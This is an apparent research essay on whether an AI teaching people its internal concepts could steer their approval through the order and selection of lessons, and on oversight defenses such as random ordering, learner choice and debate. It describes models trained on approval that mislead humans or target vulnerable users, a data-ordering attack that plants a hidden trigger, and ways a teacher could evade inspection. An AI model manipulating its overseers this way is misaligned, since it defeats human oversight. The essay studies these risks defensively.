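When exceptions appeared at a constant rate, people who had learned to rely on one feature did worse than people who had started with two. This disadvantage disappeared when the researchers introduced the exceptions gradually. In the final test, the gradual order also raised accuracy on exceptions more for the one-feature group than for the two-feature group. So a habit from earlier lessons need not be permanent, but breaking it here depended on a suitable order as well as the right examples. The researchers also knew which habit they were trying to break, because they had created it.

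Participants in these experiments were not warned that the order of the examples might mislead them, or asked to start again from a different example. Either precaution would be easy to take when teaching people, but we don't know whether it would help. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) proposes another model in which learners build a library of reusable parts, and leaves varying the order of the training material to future work. It also cites evidence that people under time pressure rely more on structures they already have. If so, learners in a hurry might find it especially hard to escape their first ideas.

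### Finding a concept and approving one

These results make it implausible that people's concepts are independent of the order of their lessons. They are weaker evidence that the order affects people's verdicts, because the egg experiments measured whether people could come up with a rule, whereas a taught human judges a translation that someone else proposes. If a researcher had shown the mixed-first group the hidden rule, many could probably have checked it against the six collisions in a minute or two and agreed that it worked. Christiano and colleagues hope for this kind of recognition, and the gap between 37.8% and 6% isn't evidence against it.

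The ambiguous collisions are harder to dismiss this way. Checking would not have helped the stripes-first group, because both rules pass the check. Order affected which rule came to mind, and people might well have approved that rule if asked. But nobody showed them the two rules together, which might have been enough to show them that the question was open.

The experiments also differ from a real course in ways that could make the effect of order larger or smaller. The egg task took about ten minutes and the first bug study about twenty. A course on an AI's ontology might last for years, which gives people time to notice their mistakes but also time to base many later ideas on them. Participants worked alone on fixed examples, while students in a course could ask questions and argue with colleagues. The experimenters also had nothing to gain if people settled on a wrong rule. They chose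 a few orders to test a theory and did not search for the one most likely to mislead a particular person.

The biggest difference is that participants never had to translate a strange set of variables back into a concept they had used all their lives. They learned new combinations of stripes, spots and colours, which they could already see and name. A lifelong concept like "the same diamond" might keep learners from being misled by a bad course, because they can test a translation against many familiar cases. The concept might also drift without their noticing, and experiments in which people learn only new rules can't distinguish these possibilities.

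## Whether a teacher can exploit order and selection on purpose

To steer a learner to a particular verdict, a teacher would have to predict how she will react to different sequences of lessons and search for one that produces that verdict. The closest evidence on whether this is possible comes from grandmasters learning ideas from a chess program, and less direct evidence comes from systems that steered people's choices in simple games. None of these experiments had an AI choose the order of lessons to win approval for a translation of its own concepts, so each tests only part of the danger.

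### Grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that human players lack and taught some of them to four of the world's best players.

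They treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations. Before AlphaZero moves, it compares many possible continuations of the game. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at step $t$ of the continuation it prefers, and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same step of a worse one. The researchers searched for a vector $v$ with few non-zero entries such that

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

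The vector then represents something that the preferred plan has more of, and nobody needs to know in advance what that is. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. To find difficult ideas, the researchers used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

This gave them far too many candidates, so they tested each one on an AI student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on the others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested the remaining candidates for novelty by checking whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the vector better than activations from human games could. This eliminated 27.1% of them, leaving about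 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

Each grandmaster then worked through three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

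| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move exposed the enemy king, which later made it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen. On new puzzles for this concept, the same grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in two of four, up from none of four before.

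Schut and colleagues tested only four players and call the study a proof of concept. They had no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles. They acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, though they think players this strong already do.

The grandmasters also didn't always do what the lessons suggested. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new puzzles and then chose another. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a puzzle on the same concept afterwards. Long experience seems to give people some resistance to new ideas, good or bad.

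A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the teacher. This is reasonable in chess, where the better player wins more games and anyone can check the results. There is no such check for a translation, and agreement would rise just as much if the lessons were leading people to a wrong translation.

The selection procedure also uncomfortably resembles steering. The researchers kept concepts because lessons on them changed how a simulated learner behaved. They selected for better play, but a developer could use the same procedure to select for approval. It is unclear how well this would work, because no grandmaster studied the rejected concepts, so we don't know whether success with the AI student predicts success with people.

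The researchers also didn't vary the order of the lessons. They chose at random which puzzles came before the lesson and which came after, and they didn't ask the grandmasters to approve a translation of the concepts. The researchers themselves had trouble putting the concepts into words, and warn that their descriptions may miss something. The grandmasters learned to use an idea that nobody could reliably state. This gives hope that people can learn an AI's concepts, but it also means that the grandmasters could have approved a poor description of an idea they used well.

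### Teaching through conversation

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems should explain themselves to people in conversation. In this approach, which they call agentic interpretability, a language model takes the initiative in explaining itself over many turns. It tracks what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help them understand the model better.

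Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a version of AlphaZero that can talk notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a new concept under the invented name "super_chess_37", designs puzzles for that player and answers questions. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone.

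A teacher like this would have much of what it needs to steer a learner. To choose a lesson that will clear up a misunderstanding, it has to predict how the learner will respond to different lessons, and it could use the same predictions to choose a lesson that leaves the misunderstanding in place. Banning it from modelling the learner would therefore make it safer but worse at teaching.

Kim and colleagues accept that the approach may be unsuitable if a model is uncooperative or successfully deceptive. Conversation can miss important behaviour, and they think methods that examine a model's internals may suit high-stakes uses better. They add that even without misalignment, a model's picture of its user may change its behaviour in subtle and undesirable ways.

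They also suggest combining the two approaches in "open-model surgery". Researchers would switch off or amplify parts of the network while the model explains what is happening, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see, and a long conversation would give it many chances to contradict itself.

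Comparing lessons with what researchers find in the network could expose a teacher that lies, but a teacher that steers only by the order of its lessons makes no false claims for the findings to contradict. In the swapped-diamond example, both lessons are true and would match whatever researchers found. The researchers would have to ask why the lesson on patterns came first, and the answer "because it is easier" might also be true.

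Conversation makes steering harder to study too. Each reply depends on what the learner has just said, so no two people follow quite the same sequence. Kim and colleagues expect this to make controlled comparisons exceptionally difficult. They suggest using language models in place of people where appropriate. This would make experiments cheaper, but it would also provide simulated learners on which a teacher could practise steering.

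People already learn a great deal this way. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, held between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The AI actively taught the user something in 67% of the conversations assessed for this, and it did so in every major area of use. An AI classifier applied the labels, so the figure depends on how well it recognised teaching. The researchers had refined its instructions until it agreed with them on all ten sample conversations in each category, which doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on new ones.

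In 72% of conversations the user led and the AI assisted, so users generally kept some control. But their requests tended to be vague and high-level, which presumably leaves the AI to decide what to explain first. The figures don't show who chose the order of the explanations or whether it affected what anyone believed. They do show that an AI teacher wouldn't need a special programme to reach learners, and that developers have plenty of conversations they can use to learn how people respond to explanations.

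### Adversaries that practise on simulated people

A system can use records of people's ordinary behaviour to learn how to steer them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built such a system in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They first recorded people doing a simple task and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to push the network's simulated choices towards a target behaviour. Finally, they used the adversary on new people.

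In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times, and after each choice they saw either a smiley face, which counted as a reward, or a sad face. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but could decide when. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target. The researchers trained the simulated person on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on another 157, who chose the target 70% of the time.

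The adversary usually began by rewarding the target square. Once a person had settled on it, the adversary placed the other square's rewards at moments when the person was unlikely to choose it, so the person never saw them. With people who tended to switch back after an unrewarded try of the other square, it placed a reward there just after they had left.

This resembles a course in which every lesson is available but the learner never opens some of them. People who met the adversary saw different rewards, so the effect isn't purely one of order.

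The second task comes closer. People saw 350 shapes in quick succession and had to press a key for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which made up 10%. The adversary could decide when the rare shapes appeared but not how many there were, and it had no information about the person doing the task. The 139 people who saw its sequences made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw random sequences. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people didn't become alert again.

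A machine can find an order that makes people do worse, without changing the content or watching them. The effect was modest, about two extra errors in 350 trials, and seems to come from lapses of attention rather than from how people form ideas. The egg experiments suggest that order could matter far more for concepts, but no adversary chose those orders.

In a third task, the adversary played a ten-round investment game with people, who decided how much money to entrust to it. When trained to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply once people had come to trust it. The researchers trained another version to make the two players' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap. The same method can therefore help or exploit people, depending on what the adversary is rewarded for.

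The most useful evidence on whether a teacher can predict which orders lead to which verdict comes from an adversary trained on the wrong kind of learner. For the square-choosing task, Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each choice from its rewards. Against the simulated human, this adversary got the target chosen only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on human data. A teacher with a poor model of people would lose much of its influence, but it wouldn't need to have seen them react to manipulation, because the human data came from people nobody was trying to steer.

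A course on an AI's ontology would be much harder to simulate, because very few people could take a course that lasts for years, whereas hundreds can spend a few minutes choosing between squares. The researchers also warn that a model of people can become unreliable when the adversary creates situations unlike those the model was trained on, and lessons in an alien ontology would be very unlike them.

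Others have applied this method to the explanations that accompany an AI's recommendations. They modelled how people combine the two, and used the model to alter the explanations so that people moved towards a chosen decision. This worked in several tasks, and people often didn't notice anything odd about the explanations. The content changed as well, so the result is about selection more than order. But it suggests that we can't rely on learners to report that someone has steered them.

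### A helpful teacher that plans badly

In *The Alignment Problem in Curriculum Learning*, Sheller and Shafto (2024) study the problem mathematically. Their teacher is cooperative but can still lead the learner away from the right answer if it has goals besides helping the learner reach it.

In their model, a learner gives probabilities to a fixed set of hypotheses. In each round the teacher picks an example, and the learner updates her beliefs by asking which hypothesis a helpful teacher would be trying to convey with it. If $\theta_n(h)$ is her probability for hypothesis $h$ after $n$ rounds, and $\theta(h)$ is the probability that the teacher aims for, the curriculum is aligned when

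$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\sum_h \big|\theta(h)-\theta_n(h)\big| = 0.$$

The teacher can choose a good example each round, or it can plan several rounds ahead to maximise a reward. The learner interprets the examples the same way in both cases, even though a teacher that plans ahead no longer chooses them as she assumes.

If the reward is just the learner's probability for the right hypothesis, planning ahead is unnecessary, and planning infinitely far ahead gives the same choices as not planning at all. Trouble starts when the teacher also tries to steer the learner away from a particular mistake. Sheller and Shafto simulated a teacher with the reward

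$$R = 10\,d(\theta,\text{bad}) - d(\theta,\text{true}),$$

where $d$ measures how far the learner's beliefs are from complete certainty in a hypothesis. This teacher cares ten times as much about avoiding the bad hypothesis as about reaching the true one. When it planned one or two rounds ahead, the learner's probability for the true hypothesis fell.

A constructed example shows how this happens. Suppose a learner is considering three translations of "same diamond": by its history, which is right, by its pattern, and by its image on the screen. The teacher is especially keen to avoid the image translation. Their measure of distance works out as $2(1-\theta(h))$, which gives these rewards:

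| Learner's beliefs | History | Pattern | Image | Teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 40% | 40% | 20% | 14.8 |
| After lesson A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 17.2 |
| After lesson B | 30% | 68% | 2% | 18.2 |

The teacher prefers lesson B, even though it makes the learner less likely to accept the right translation. The teacher's reward does not favour the pattern translation, which gains only because lesson B is so effective against the image translation.

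Sheller and Shafto also give a condition that is sufficient to prevent this. Let $\pi_d$ be the probability that the teacher chooses example $d$, and $T_d(\theta)$ the learner's beliefs after she sees it. For a learner with beliefs $\theta$, the condition is

$$\sum_d \pi_d(\theta)\,\big(T_d(\theta)(h)-\theta(h)\big) > 0,$$

where $h$ is the target hypothesis. In words, the next lesson must on average raise her confidence in the target. If this holds whatever she currently believes, she will end up at the target. In the example, lesson A raises her confidence in the history translation by 20 points and lesson B lowers it by 10, so the teacher would have to choose A more than a third of the time.

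The condition would be hard to apply to an AI's ontology. Anyone checking it would have to know which translation is right, but people who knew that wouldn't need the course. The guarantee also applies to an endless series of lessons and a learner who had every hypothesis in mind from the start. When a finite course ends, she could still have the wrong belief.

"Aligned" also has a weaker meaning here than the word might suggest. A curriculum counts as aligned if the learner comes to believe whatever the teacher aims to convey, even if that is the pattern translation. The theory is most useful as a warning about well-meaning teachers, such as one whose developers added a large penalty for a mistake they particularly feared.

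### What training on approval has produced

Training on human approval could select lessons by the judgments they lead people to make, but the evidence so far is about answers rather than lessons. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which commonly serves to train models to give answers people rate highly. They asked people to judge the models' answers within a few minutes. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming problems.

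In another experiment from 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An AI teacher that did the same with its learners could pass an inspection in which overseers took the course themselves, if none of the overseers were susceptible.

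In a similar but much milder case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Nobody had intended to make the model flatter users, which supports the argument that selection for approval can produce such behavior without any plan to deceive.

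These systems could change what they said, including by making false or one-sided claims. A teacher restricted to true lessons would have fewer ways to win approval. Training would favour whichever of those worked best, which might or might not include changing the order of lessons.

### Attacks that only reorder training data

Someone can attack a neural network by changing only the order of its training examples. The network adjusts slightly after each batch of examples, and each adjustment starts from where the last one ended. For example, suppose a network consists of a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example it sees. If it sees 1 and then −1, it moves to 0.5 and then to −0.25. In the opposite order, it ends at 0.25. Developers normally shuffle the examples and go through them many times, which largely evens out the effect of order.

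*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, a 2021 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, showed that an attacker can interfere with a network's training by changing only the order of its examples. One badly ordered pass through the data could slow learning or undo earlier progress. The attacker could also teach a network to respond to a hidden trigger that appeared in none of the examples, by picking ordinary batches whose combined adjustments to the network resembled those from a batch containing the trigger.

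This is only an analogy for human learning. People don't adjust a fixed set of numbers by a known rule, and they can remember an earlier lesson and reconsider it. The attacker could also calculate how a batch would change the network, or estimate the change using a similar network. A teacher can judge a lesson's effect on a person only from what that person says and does.

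## Taking the choice of order away from the AI

Overseers could shuffle a person's lessons, as developers already shuffle a neural network's training examples. They could also let the person choose what to study next, or let a second AI challenge the first one's choices. Each of these makes it harder for the AI to influence the verdict through the order of lessons, but the AI could still influence it in other ways.

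### Drawing the order by lot

A random draw could work like this:

1. The AI submits all its lessons in their final wording, and the overseers fix the point at which the learner will give her verdict.
2. The overseers decide which lessons have to come before which.
3. A public lottery that the AI can't influence picks one of the orders that meet those requirements.
4. The learner takes the lessons in that order, and her verdict counts. Nobody may draw again because they dislike it.

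The AI can then no longer search for an order that leads to approval, so even if it could perfectly predict every learner, it would do no better than chance.

A puzzle called the secretary problem gives an idea of how much a random order can be worth. A manager interviews $n$ candidates one at a time, has to hire or reject each on the spot, and wants the best. If they arrive in random order, she should reject the first $m$ and then hire the first who beats everyone before. This finds the best candidate with probability

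$$\frac{m}{n}\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{m+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n-1}\right).$$

With ten candidates, she does best by rejecting the first three, which gives her a 40% chance of success. As Gupta and Singla (2020) explain in *Random-Order Models*, with many candidates she should reject about the first 37%, and her chance of success is also about 37%.

An adversary who sets the order can do her much more harm. He can send in candidates who are each far better than the last, up to a point that he picks at random, and follow them with hopeless ones. The manager can't tell whether the improvement will continue until the next candidate walks in, so she can only guess. Her chance of hiring the best one falls to $1/n$, which is 10% with ten candidates and 1% with a hundred. *Secretary Problems with Interactive Ordinal Queries* (2026) includes a proof that no method can guarantee her a better chance.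 Advance notice may not help much. *The Secretary Problem with a Stochastic Precursor* (2026) covers the case where she gets a signal no later than the moment the best candidate arrives. Unless the signal gets stronger in proportion to the number of candidates, her chance still shrinks towards zero as that number grows.

A learner resembles the manager if she settles on the first convincing meaning of "same diamond" and never reconsiders it. Many people in the egg experiments behaved roughly like this, but a learner can go back to an earlier lesson. The puzzle also shows a limit of shuffling, because the adversary still chooses the candidates. If no lesson mentions the history variables, no order will lead the learner to the history translation.

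A partial shuffle can be enough. Suppose the manager rejects the first half of the candidates and then hires the next one who beats everyone so far. She succeeds if the best candidate is in the second half and the second-best is in the first. The best is in the second half with probability 1/2, and the second-best is then in the first half with probability at least 1/2, so her chance of success is at least 1/4. Gupta and Singla point out that this holds even if an adversary arranges the candidates within each half, as long as chance decides who is in which half. A course could do the same by drawing lots to decide which lessons go in the first half, letting the teacher arrange each half sensibly, and asking the learner not to settle on a translation before halfway.

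Other mixtures of chance and planning give much less protection. In a construction from *Secretary Problems with Non-Uniform Arrival Order* (2015), chance decides which half of the candidates come first and where among them the best one appears. The others in each half arrive from worst to best. The manager again sees the candidates steadily improve, and her probability of choosing the best one is at most $2/n$, or 2% with a hundred candidates.

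### Getting control back through prerequisites

Some lessons make no sense without earlier ones, so the second step of the procedure is hard to avoid. But if the overseers let the AI specify which lessons depend on which, the AI can regain control of the order. The table shows this for ten lessons, including one that introduces the pattern variables and another that introduces the history variables.

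| Prerequisites that the AI declares | Orders left | Chance that patterns come before histories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,628,800 | 50% |
| Patterns before histories, and nothing else | 1,814,400 | 100% |
| Two chains of five, with patterns first in one and histories last in the other | 252 | 99.6% |
| A single chain of ten, with patterns before histories | 1 | 100% |

The number of remaining orders is a poor guide to how much control the AI has. One declared prerequisite leaves more than 1.8 million orders but determines the only thing that matters in this example. With two chains, histories come before patterns in just one of the 252 orders, even though the lottery looks fair.

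Even if no lesson had prerequisites, the AI could influence what people learn first by repeating material. If nine of the ten lessons explain the pattern variables and one explains the history variables, a random shuffle puts histories first only one time in ten. If the lesson on histories also opened with a paragraph about patterns, every order would start with patterns. And if the AI can pick its ten lessons from twenty, it can choose among 184,756 sets before anyone shuffles them.

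### When a random order teaches nothing

Overseers could ignore the declared prerequisites and shuffle everything, but the learner might then learn nothing. Computer scientists usually call a type of concept learnable if some method is very likely to find a close approximation of any concept of that type, in a reasonable time and from a reasonable number of random examples. Under widely accepted assumptions from cryptography, some types, including logical formulas of moderate size, are not learnable in this sense. *Teaching with IMPACT* (Trimbach and Littman, 2019) shows that several of these become learnable with a helpful teacher who divides the course into rounds.

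The teacher can only hide some examples in each round. It can't invent examples, change their labels or talk to the learner. After every round, the learner stores what it has learned as a new feature that it can use in later rounds.

In one experiment, the learner saw strings of ten bits. The label depended on whether four particular bits contained an odd number of ones. This rule is hard to discover because knowing three of the four bits gives only a 50% chance of guessing the label. In simplified form, the teacher started with examples in which the last two of these bits were equal, so the first two determined the label. The learner stored that result, then added the third bit and finally the fourth. With about 100 examples, this learner reliably classified every test string correctly, while seven standard algorithms that received all the examples at once were within 10% of random guessing.

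Trimbach and Littman didn't try the rounds in random order, but doing so could fail. In the simplified version, only one of the six possible orders of the three stages teaches each feature before the learner needs it. If ten lessons formed a single chain, a full shuffle would produce the right order one time in 3,628,800.

If the overseers follow a false chain of prerequisites, they let the AI control the order, but nobody learns the concept if they ignore a real one. They could test the AI's claims by giving a few volunteers a later lesson without the one it supposedly requires. If the volunteers can still use the later lesson to predict the video, the AI's claim was false. A chain of ten lessons would need nine such tests, one for each link. If the volunteers can't make the prediction, the result is harder to interpret, since the AI might have written the later lesson so that it needed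 the earlier one.

Trimbach and Littman also assume that the teacher knows the target concept and wants the learner to reach it. Their teacher makes the concept learnable by hiding certain examples, but a less helpful teacher could hide the cases where a wrong translation fails.

### Letting the learner choose

Another option is to let the learner choose the order. The overseers give her a list of topics, she picks one, and the AI teaches it. She can then ask questions, go back or pick another topic, and she gives her verdict at a point fixed in advance. The AI can still try to predict her choices.

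There is some evidence that people learn well when they choose their own examples. In *Is it better to select or to receive?* (2014), Markant and Gureckis compared people who chose their examples with people who received them, including some who saw exactly what another participant had chosen. They attribute the advantage of choosing to people picking examples that test the idea they have in mind. The same examples may be less useful to someone with a different idea.

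MacDonald and Frank (2016) repeated the experiment in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* People had to learn to tell from an antenna's size and angle which of two channels it received. Some designed antennas to test, while others saw random ones. When a single feature determined the channel, the designers did better by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original experiment. In a follow-up, people who saw the same antennas as the designers but hadn't chosen them did worse.

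These comparisons may exaggerate the value of choosing. Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, warn that the lack of control may distract people who follow someone else's choices. They add that these people may also need a moment to attend to each new example, while the chooser already knows what is coming.

The benefit was also much smaller in a real course. *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* (Carvalho, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2016) followed 2,061 students who did homework on the mean, median and mode. Some chose which to practise next, and others got a sequence that another student had chosen. Both groups later averaged 84% on the exam questions about the topic, so letting students choose did no visible harm. Students who kept practising the same concept did slightly better if they had chosen to do so, but this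 difference explained less than 0.2% of the variation in scores. The test had only four questions, and students had already averaged 72% before the homework, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### What the learner can't choose

People can't ask about concepts they have never heard of. MacDonald and Frank report that in the original antenna experiment, choosing gave no benefit when the concept didn't match people's initial ideas, although their replication found a smaller benefit in that case. The concepts in an alien ontology would match people's initial ideas far less well than any antenna concept.

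People also prefer examples that help them decide between two possibilities over examples that bear on all the possibilities at once, as Markant, Settles and Gureckis found in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*. Suppose a learner is wondering whether "same diamond" refers to the image variables or the pattern variables. She will probably ask for a lesson that distinguishes these two. If the lesson favours the pattern variables, she may feel that she has settled the matter without ever hearing about a third possibility, histories. Whoever suggested the first two possibilities has then influenced her conclusion, even though she chose every lesson.

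A second experiment by MacDonald and Frank suggests a partial remedy. People who saw random antennas first and then designed their own improved more than people who did the reverse, and they designed more informative antennas. A learner could start with an assigned introduction and choose her lessons afterwards, but someone would have to write the introduction.

The AI may also write the list of topics. If it leaves only the lesson on histories off the list until the learner has taken the one on patterns, it has in effect made patterns a prerequisite for histories. She can still choose among 1,814,400 orders, but patterns comes before histories in all of them.

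She might not notice, because people can feel in control when they aren't. In *Do it yourself*, Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025) taught 95 children aged five to seven what determines how much water an object displaces. Half predicted the result of each demonstration, while the others watched the predictions of a fictional child whose starting beliefs resembled their own. Neither group could change what the demonstrations showed, but the children who made predictions reported more autonomy, averaging 4.2 compared with 3.7. They also scored 75% on a test of new problems, compared with 67%, though the evidence for this difference is fairly weak (one-tailed p = 0.04). Taking part may help people learn, but a learner's sense that she directed her own course gives the overseers little evidence of who actually did.

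### Letting a rival AI contest the course

A learner who can't ask about histories could still hear about them from another AI. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 to help people judge questions that are too hard for them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement to something a person can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first goes through the function line by line, and the second objects to a single call to a library. By the end, they disagree only about which version of the library the company uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

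A debate about a curriculum could work similarly. The first AI proposes a translation and a course. Its rival can then add a lesson, ask for a different order, or describe a case where the translation would give a wrong answer. The first AI replies, and they continue until the learner can judge the point still in dispute. Developers reward whichever AI she sides with.

The first AI can then no longer hide something from the learner merely by leaving it out. But in the swapped-diamond example, the rival can't just add the lesson on histories at the end, because a learner who started with patterns would treat it as extra detail. The rival would do better to challenge the translation by pointing out that it calls the stone on the pedestal "the same diamond" after a thief has taken the original. The learner can judge that case with the concept she had before the course.

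This is harder to arrange than a lottery, since it requires a second AI that understands the net about as well as the first. Developers would also have to prevent the two from cooperating. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that even when a debate ends in the correct verdict, the debaters may be free to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and what order to put them in.

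### When nobody can find the flaw

The rival may know that the translation is wrong without being able to show where. In the debate literature, this is the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can tell which part has the false answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this problem with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. An AI could likewise break a wrong translation into thousands of small correspondences between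 variables, nearly all of them correct. The same problem arose in earlier experiments with debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into parts, and an estimator, Bob, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until a person judges the last one. Alice earns points only if she has correctly said in which direction Bob was wrong.

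Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about 0.01. She gains very little from hiding the flaw, because she can't find it either.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat a correct argument if it is fragile. An honest Alice is sure to do well only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing, for some fairly small number $\rho$. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has $\rho = 4$. With a 5%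 doubt about each study, the claim has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. An argument with ten steps that all have to be right has $\rho = 10$, so a 5% doubt about each step could make it 50% likely to fail.

A course in which every lesson depends on the one before resembles the second kind of argument, so the protocol might reject a correct translation that people could reach only through a long chain of essential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, since a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making an unstable argument.

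Even when arguments are stable, the guaranteed reward can be small and the bound on Bob's computation can be large. With three levels of parts, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least $1/\rho^4$, which is 1/256 when $\rho$ is 4 but only 1/10,000 when it is 10. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each round. This factor is 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten.

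A July 2026 revision reports an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the authors found the mistake and replaced the definition with one that uses the probability of each part separately. Experiments on debate have shown some encouraging results, but most used language models as judges instead of people.

Even the corrected theorem assumes that human judgment is an oracle, which gives the same answer to the same question no matter what came before. Path dependence would violate this assumption. If the last question in a debate is whether a certain variable means "same diamond", a taught human's answer may depend on which lessons she heard first. The assumption is much safer if the debate ends with a question she could have answered before the course, such as whether the owner still has the stone he bought.

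### A lottery among independent courses

Overseers could combine these methods to avoid some of their drawbacks. For example, they could ask several teams of people to each write a complete course without consulting the others, and then draw one of the courses by lot for each learner. The lessons would still build on one another, because each team would arrange its own course sensibly, and the AI wouldn't choose which course anyone took.

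Suppose there are five teams, and each has an independent 20% chance of accidentally writing a course that leads learners to the wrong verdict. If the AI could choose among the five courses, the chance that it would find at least one bad one is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

With a lottery, the chance that a learner gets a bad course is 20%. Adding five more teams would raise that chance to 89% if the AI chose the course, but leave it at 20% with a lottery. So the lottery stops the AI from exploiting the teams' mistakes, but it doesn't make those mistakes less common.

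In the secretary problem, a lottery among a few orders can be worse than a full shuffle. *Optimal Algorithms for Free Order Multiple-Choice Secretary* (2022) shows that for infinitely many values of $n$, a manager with a fixed hiring rule has less than the usual 37% chance of hiring the best candidate if the lottery draws from fewer than $n$ equally likely orders. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, which could be tiny.

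The other two methods could then make up for mistakes in the course the lottery picked. The learner would take that course first, then spend some time on questions of her own, the order that worked better in MacDonald and Frank's experiment. Before she gave her verdict, a rival AI could describe, in ordinary words, a few cases it expected the translation to get wrong.

All this would take far more work than letting the AI teach. The teams would also have to be independent, which would be difficult to arrange because they have to learn the net before they can write about it. If the same AI taught all five teams and began with patterns each time, they might all start their own courses with patterns, and the lottery would only choose among five versions of the AI's course. The teams could reduce this risk by studying different parts of the net with different tools, but they would then need even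 longer to understand it.

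## Comparing people who learned by different paths

Overseers can also check the results of the courses by teaching several people the AI's concepts by different paths, keeping the learners apart, and asking them all the same questions, in ordinary language, about concrete events. The overseers withhold approval wherever the answers differ. Nobody has to know the right answers in advance, so overseers can use this check on cases they don't understand.

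### Questions that mean the same to everyone

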